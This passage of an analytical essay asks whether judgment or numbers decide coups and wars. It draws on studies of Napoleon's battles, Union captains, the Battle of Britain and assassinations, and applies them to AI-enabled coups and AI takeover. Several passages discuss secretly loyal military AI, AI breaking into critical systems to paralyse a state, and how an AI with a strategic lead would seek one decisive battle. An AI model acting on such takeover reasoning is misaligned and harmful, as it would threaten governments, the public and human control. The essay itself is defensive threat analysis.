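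Executive coups also leave more room for mistakes. *Coups and Regimes* lists 13 coup attempts in Venezuela since 1950, none of which succeeded. Yet Davidson calls Venezuela the best example of an executive coup ending a democracy. Chávez went to prison after his failed coup in 1992, was later elected president, and began the process that left the country widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. An AI adviser that sometimes erred could still be very useful to someone attempting an executive coup.

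Davidson says the US military today would be very unlikely to help a president break the law, because its members are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be. Military robots would have no such loyalty unless somebody programmed it into them. Current law might allow them to be programmed to follow only the head of state's orders.

Machines like these would change the coordination game, because their choice of side needn't depend on what they expect the others to do. Davidson argues that if 10% of them were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Human soldiers also tend to do nothing when they are unsure who is winning, but a rumor or a speech can change their minds. Whether the machines did nothing would depend on default instructions that someone had written long before the coup.

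Those instructions matter a great deal because, if the other 90% resisted together, each of the plotter's machines would again have to be 81 times as effective as an opponent. Doubling the loyal share to 20% would lower this only to 16 times. With 60%, the plotter could win an open fight without having to make anyone believe anything. The outcome therefore depends on other people's choices unless the loyal force is large enough to turn the coup back into a battle, where labor matters most.

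Between those extremes, human officers would still be guessing, but guessing would be easier if the robot units ran copies of one model. If one unit publicly obeyed an illegal order, officers would have good reason to expect the same from the others. This could spread belief in the coup faster than a radio announcement, and a public refusal could end the attempt just as quickly. Doubt about whether their soldiers would fire helped to stop the Soviet plotters in 1991, but a plotter who had tested an AI army in private might not have that doubt.

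Disabling a state is easier than running one. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's model, argues that AI able to break into important computer systems lets a smaller group cause serious political disruption. A few copies of such an AI might now do what Malaparte wanted squads to do at the telephone exchange. But the general strike also disrupted Berlin, and it brought down Kapp because he had promised to govern. A group that shut down the power would still need officials and engineers, human or artificial, willing to take its orders the next day.

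Governments could try to prevent this by instructing military AI to resist an unlawful seizure of power as well as refuse to join one. That would deal with Davidson's passive 90%. But the machines would then have to judge which side was acting lawfully, perhaps within minutes and from false reports. If they all ran the same model, they could all make the same mistake and attack the legitimate government.

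## What the statistics of war say about numbers and leaders

Most coups are over within days, before either side can train new troops or build more weapons. Wars between great powers can last for years, and in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), the military historian Cathal Nolan argues that brilliant generals seldom decide them. In his view, such generals can win a battle or even a campaign, but a long war goes to the side that can lose battles, replace its losses and keep fighting. That ability comes from population, industry, money, allies and public resolve. Such wars usually end in attrition, in which one side wears down the other's forces and resources.

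Nolan's examples include some of the most admired victories in history. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but Rome raised new armies and Carthage lost the war. Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805, but within ten years he had lost his empire. Germany overran most of Europe between 1939 and 1941, which in Nolan's view only delayed a foreseeable catastrophe. The eventual winners suffered repeated defeats while they mobilized their people and found allies.

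If the same holds for an AI attempting a takeover, a brilliant opening attack would be worth little unless it ended the war. Governments that survived could mobilize, and the AI might then need more factories, electricity and machines than they had.

But these examples are better evidence about generals than about strategic judgment as a whole. Hitler chose to invade the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting, and declared war on the United States six months later. If Germany was bound to lose to those three countries together, the decision to fight them all mattered more than anything its generals did afterward. Nolan partly agrees, and blames vain leaders for promising short wars and getting long ones.

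Nolan also concedes that the patient side doesn't always win. Prussia won its three wars under Bismarck quickly and kept what it gained. The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won over 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. Only the recent figure fits Nolan's argument, though a country can start a war without staking everything on a quick victory.

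### Napoleon, or seven times the soldiers

Nolan chose famous cases, so a long list of ordinary battles makes a fairer test. In *Butcher's Bills*, Hickman (2023) collected 945 engagements between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, including sieges, raids and skirmishes. Hickman recorded the result of each one, along with the number of soldiers on each side, whether Napoleon was in command, and a few other factors, such as the number of national armies involved. Hickman then used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of a better result for the French when the others stayed the same.

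In this kind of model, a factor with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. The coefficient for the ratio of French to enemy soldiers is 0.257, so adding one to the ratio multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The coefficient for Napoleon is 1.608, so having him in command multiplies them by about 5. If the French had an even chance against an army of equal size, doubling their numbers would raise that chance to about 56%, and putting Napoleon in command would raise it to about 83%. To match his effect with numbers alone, they would have needed more than seven times as many soldiers as the enemy.

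That comparison probably makes Napoleon look better than he was. He may have had better troops than other French commanders, and as head of state he could choose which battles to attend. The model also treats numbers oddly. Doubling a French army from half the enemy's size to the same size raises the ratio of French to enemy troops by 0.5, but doubling it again raises the ratio by 1. A few skirmishes with enormous ratios can also make each extra unit look less valuable than it is in an ordinary battle.

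Hickman's paper also contains errors, including two opposite definitions of the ratio. Only one of them, French soldiers divided by enemy soldiers, fits the published averages (4.2 in French victories and 1.3 in defeats). Hickman calculates that the whole model explains only about 6% of the variation in results. It leaves out terrain, weather, morale and luck.

Hickman also cites Felix Lotzin's analysis of 158 major battles, which found that Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds of winning for every 17,000 French soldiers on the field. Taken literally, this means he quadrupled the odds with 34,000 soldiers and multiplied them by eight with 51,000. The pattern can't continue forever, but it makes sense that good command is worth more when there are more soldiers to direct. If so, adding labor raises the value of judgment, and it is a mistake to treat the two as alternatives.

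Researchers disagree about how much numbers matter. Hickman mentions two earlier studies, one of 1,088 battles between 1618 and 1905 and the other of 60 engagements in Italy during the Second World War. The ratio of forces does not predict the winner well in either data set, as the Dupuy Institute, a military research organization, also reports. By contrast, *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analyzes battles from 1600 to 1973 and finds that superior numbers remained crucial throughout.

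Commanders' choices about when to fight may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose doubling an army's numbers raises its chance of winning on open ground from 50% to 70%. If outnumbered armies fight only behind walls that bring their chances back to 50%, the records will show no advantage for larger armies, even though more troops would improve an army's chances in any given battle. Coup plotters who attempt only promising coups distort the success rate in a similar way. Numbers may matter more in Hickman's data because its raids and skirmishes probably include more fights that the weaker side couldn't avoid.

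### Numbers that survive long enough to count

Political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks the usual debate leaves out how armies fight. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarizes his book *Military Power* (2004), which sorts explanations of victory into three groups. These emphasize numbers, including population and military spending; better technology; or force employment, Biddle's term for the tactics and doctrine by which an army uses what it has. Biddle considers each view plausible but unproven, and says that predictions based on force employment have a poor record too.

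Biddle argues that since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops who advance in the open die before their numbers can help. Armies that survive use what he calls the modern system. Their soldiers spread out and stay behind cover, some fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others move, and small units act on their own. Numbers can decide the outcome when both armies fight this way, but if only one does, the other's numbers may help it very little.

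Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts overestimated how many soldiers the United States would lose. Even the closest forecast was more than twice the actual number, and some official forecasts were over 200 times too high. Biddle thinks one reason was that the analysts counted Iraq's troops and weapons without asking how well Iraq would use them.

Data on battles also suggest that quality matters more than quantity. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), the political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of which side won. Earlier studies had found that troop numbers, weapons stocks and defense budgets predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. But income per person doesn't measure judgment. Rich countries can afford better weapons, longer training and more educated soldiers, so his result fits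 several explanations.

Force employment is hard to classify as either labor or judgment. Senior officers choose a way of fighting years before a war, and that choice guides millions of later ones, much as the choices of Van den Steen's strategist do. But the modern system works only if thousands of junior leaders can make sensible decisions under fire without waiting for orders.

### Eight thousand captains

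The Union Army's unusually good records from the American Civil War provide evidence about junior leaders. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) used data on 2.2 million Union soldiers to follow 8,537 companies week by week. Each company started with about a hundred soldiers and was led by a captain. Most soldiers were volunteers, about one in ten deserted, and the army executed only 147 deserters, so captains had to hold their companies together mostly by means other than the threat of execution.

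Ferrara and colleagues measured good leadership in a way that didn't depend on who won. They estimated how many desertions each captain prevented in weeks without fighting, when soldiers left because of boredom, disease, bad food or homesickness, after allowing for the size and makeup of the company. Then they looked at the same captains' companies in 19 major battles. During each battle and the two days after it, desertions rose by 2.5% in companies with better-than-average captains and by 4.3% in the others.

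Ferrara and colleagues checked whether better captains just had more loyal soldiers. They studied companies whose captain had died in the previous battle, since those captains weren't replaced because of poor results. When the new captain was better than the old one, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7%. Maps of the battles also showed that good captains didn't keep their companies farther from the enemy. Good captains and their soldiers were more likely to die in battle.

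Captains explained more of the differences in desertion than colonels or generals did. In a newspaper column about the study, *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*, Van Dam (2026) reports that a captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general. Van Dam concludes that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than one with a brilliant general and bad captains.

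The data don't support that conclusion, because an army can prevent desertion and still lose. On the main day of a major battle, a soldier had a 3.9% chance of deserting, and a captain who was one standard deviation better lowered it by 1.6 percentage points. The average company had 68 soldiers, so a better captain kept about one more soldier in the line. If every captain in an army of 100,000 improved by that much, the army would keep about 1,600 more soldiers. That gain is useful, but a general could waste it within an hour by attacking in the wrong place.

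The design of the comparison also favors captains. Two companies under the same general can have very different desertion rates, and the general can't explain that difference. In addition, Ferrara and colleagues compared the ranks using the weeks without fighting, when a general's battle plans mattered least. A UCLA Anderson Review article on an earlier version of the study points out that generals set tactics and strategy, even though they did less to keep units together.

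Good captains may even have made bad orders deadlier. If a general orders a hopeless attack, a company with an inspiring captain keeps going when it would otherwise have run away and survived. The higher death rate in well-led companies fits this, although it could also be because they fought harder in attacks that were worth making.

Good captains were hard to identify. Ferrara and colleagues couldn't predict who would lead well from a captain's age, wealth, literacy or previous job, and the army didn't promote the best captains any faster. Captains improved with practice, mostly in their first few months, but the gain was small compared with the differences between captains.

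### Replaying the Battle of Britain

Judging a general's plan usually means imagining how the battle would have gone under a different one. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, found a way to do this using almost nothing but records. In summer and autumn 1940, the German air force tried to win control of the air over southern England so that Germany could invade. The British kept enough fighter pilots to deny it that control. Historians have argued since about whether Germany could have won by starting earlier or choosing different targets.

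The method, known as bootstrapping, treats each day of fighting as one draw from all the days that might have happened. A computer builds an alternative campaign by picking days at random from the real record. It can pick some days several times and others not at all. After 10,000 such campaigns, we can count how many the British won.

Weighted bootstrapping picks some kinds of day more often than others. Suppose that a side in a 100-day campaign used poor tactics for 70 days and good ones for the last 30. To simulate a switch after 40 days, the computer picks a poor-tactics day 40% of the time and a good-tactics day 60%. Fagan and colleagues did the same with German targets, for example by picking more days when Germany mainly attacked airfields.

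They measured British strength after t days of the campaign as

pilots at the start + 0.85 × 11 × t − pilots lost

Britain was training about 11 new fighter pilots a day. Each counts as 0.85 of an experienced pilot because new pilots were more likely to be lost in their first month. Germany wins if British strength stays below a threshold for about ten days before a date when the tides would have allowed a landing.

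Nobody knows what that threshold was, so Fagan and colleagues set it by asking how close a historian thinks the real battle was. If the historian thinks Britain had a 50% chance of winning, the threshold that produces this result is about 1,438 pilots. If the historian thinks Britain had a 97.7% chance, it is about 1,329. The same threshold then gives Britain's chance of winning if Germany had acted differently:

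| What Germany does | If Britain's real chance was 50% | If Britain's real chance was 97.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps attacking airfields instead of switching to London in September | 9.1% | 63.7% |
| Attacks airfields much more and never targets London | 1.1% | 33.6% |
| Starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Starts earlier and never targets London | Almost 0% | 0.4% |

Two German decisions, when to start and what to bomb, could turn a nearly certain British victory into a nearly certain defeat, even though the kinds of aircraft stayed the same and both sides still made thousands of flights.

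These results rest on the assumption that additional days of each kind would have gone like the real ones. The British might have adapted to longer attacks on their airfields by moving squadrons north or changing tactics. The measure also counts only British pilots, so a campaign could qualify as a German victory even if Germany had run out of bombers. And a German victory in the air wouldn't have won the war, because the invasion fleet would still have had to get past the Royal Navy.

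Fagan and colleagues doubt that Germany could have made the better choices. Its air force was still fighting in France for most of June, and by the end of that campaign it had lost 1,428 aircraft, about half its operational strength. Choosing the right airfields would have required much better intelligence, since the Germans sometimes bombed airfields that had nothing to do with British fighters. They switched to London partly because they thought the British had already withdrawn from the south. A better strategist with the same information might have made the same mistake.

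The results are also sensitive to resources. Over about three months, good and bad days mostly cancel out, so British strength in the simulated campaigns typically varies by only about 55 pilots. If Britain lost one more pilot a day for 80 days because of better German targeting, a 50% chance of a British victory would fall to about 7%. If Britain instead trained one more pilot a day over the same period, an increase of only 9%, its chance would rise from 50% to about 89%. A small daily advantage can therefore decide a campaign of attrition, whether it comes from a good decision or a bigger training program.

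Part of the benefit of starting earlier also comes from numbers. Three weeks before the campaign began, Britain had about 165 fewer fighter pilots, and its pilots would have had less training. Starting then would have been a good decision largely because it exploited a temporary shortage. Someone planning an AI takeover might face a similar choice if defenders were still patching their software.

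### When an assassin misses

A national leader's effect is hard to measure because countries usually change leaders for reasons that also affect everything else. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken therefore looked for changes that depended on luck. They found 298 serious attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), counting only those where someone fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon. The leader died in 59 of them.

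Once an assassin fires, whether the leader dies is largely chance. Jones and Olken could therefore compare countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived, as if the outcome had been assigned at random. They also checked that, apart from the type of weapon, the features of the attack and the state of the country beforehand did little to predict whether the leader would die. Ferrara and colleagues used the deaths of captains in a similar way.

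When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy over the next year than when the assassin failed. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. Some effects were still visible a decade or more afterward. The deaths of democratic leaders produced no substantial changes in institutions. Leaders' deaths also seemed to make small conflicts worse and perhaps helped to end large ones.

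This is the strongest evidence here that one person can change a country's future, but it isn't direct evidence about judgment. An autocrat may hold a government together simply because everyone expects everyone else to obey, as Inca officials did with Atahualpa. If so, the autocrat's death matters even if their decisions were no better than anyone else's. The 13 points also combine the effects of successful and failed attempts, because a failed attempt may give the autocrat an excuse to crack down on opponents. Jones and Olken found some signs of this, although successful assassinations seemed to have a much larger effect.

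The result doesn't help much with predicting who would win a war either, because moving toward democracy is different from losing power to a foreign army. But it suggests that a group trying to take over a country might gain more by removing or controlling an autocrat than a democratic leader, whose successor takes office under existing rules.

### How many defeats each side can survive

Nolan and Hickman can both be right, because a war may take many battles. Suppose the side with the better general has an 80% chance of winning each battle, close to Hickman's estimate for Napoleon. If each side loses the war at its third defeat, the better general's side wins the war 94% of the time. But if the other side has enough people and factories to hold out until its tenth defeat, the better general's side wins only 56% of the time.

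| Chance of winning each battle | War of one battle | Both sides lose at their third defeat | The other side loses only at its tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 56% |

The last column shows why resources matter so much in a long war, but it doesn't support Nolan's claim that there is little room for genius, because without the better general the weaker side would have had only a 2% chance. The general's advantage matters much less if it shrinks to 60% per battle, and long wars give opponents time to shrink it. By 1808, according to Hickman, most European armies had light infantry organized much as the French did, and Prussia modernized its army and society after Napoleon humiliated it. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption held here among rivals who survived long enough to copy.

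An AI with a temporary lead in strategy would therefore want one battle to decide the war. Its opponents would want to ensure that no single attack could defeat them, for instance by keeping some power stations and military computers separate from the rest.

Even winning by endurance can depend on judgment. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, he had about 600,000 soldiers and the tsar had 400,000. On the advice of his general Barclay de Tolly, the tsar avoided a decisive battle while his troops destroyed food and shelter and attacked the French supply lines. Napoleon had only 95,000 soldiers left when he reached Moscow. Nolan counts 1812 as a victory for strategic depth, and Russia did need the land to retreat across, but the tsar could have wasted that advantage by fighting at the border.

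None of these data sets shows directly that judgment matters most in short contests and resources in long ones. The Battle of Britain was a months-long battle of attrition, yet changing the targets could apparently have reversed the result. The effects of killing an autocrat lasted for years. A proper test would compare many short and long wars, using a measure of each leader's ability that didn't depend on who won. Ferrara and colleagues had such a measure for captains, but nobody seems to have one for generals or heads of state.

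The Union captains suggest that some kinds of judgment can be divided among many people. Thousands of them led companies at the same time, and they could make most of their daily decisions without waiting for one another. No captain could decide whether to invade the South, but together they affected how well the army carried out that decision. Many capable AI copies might help a takeover in the same way, by making good local decisions about thousands of separate tasks.

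The Union Army couldn't tell in advance who would be a good captain, and it couldn't duplicate the ones it found. An AI developer could test many versions of a model and put copies of the best one in charge of every team, though all the teams would then share its weaknesses. But teams of AIs that never considered deserting would need a captain to decide where to attack or when to retreat, not to maintain discipline, and the Union records don't measure how much good captains helped with those decisions.
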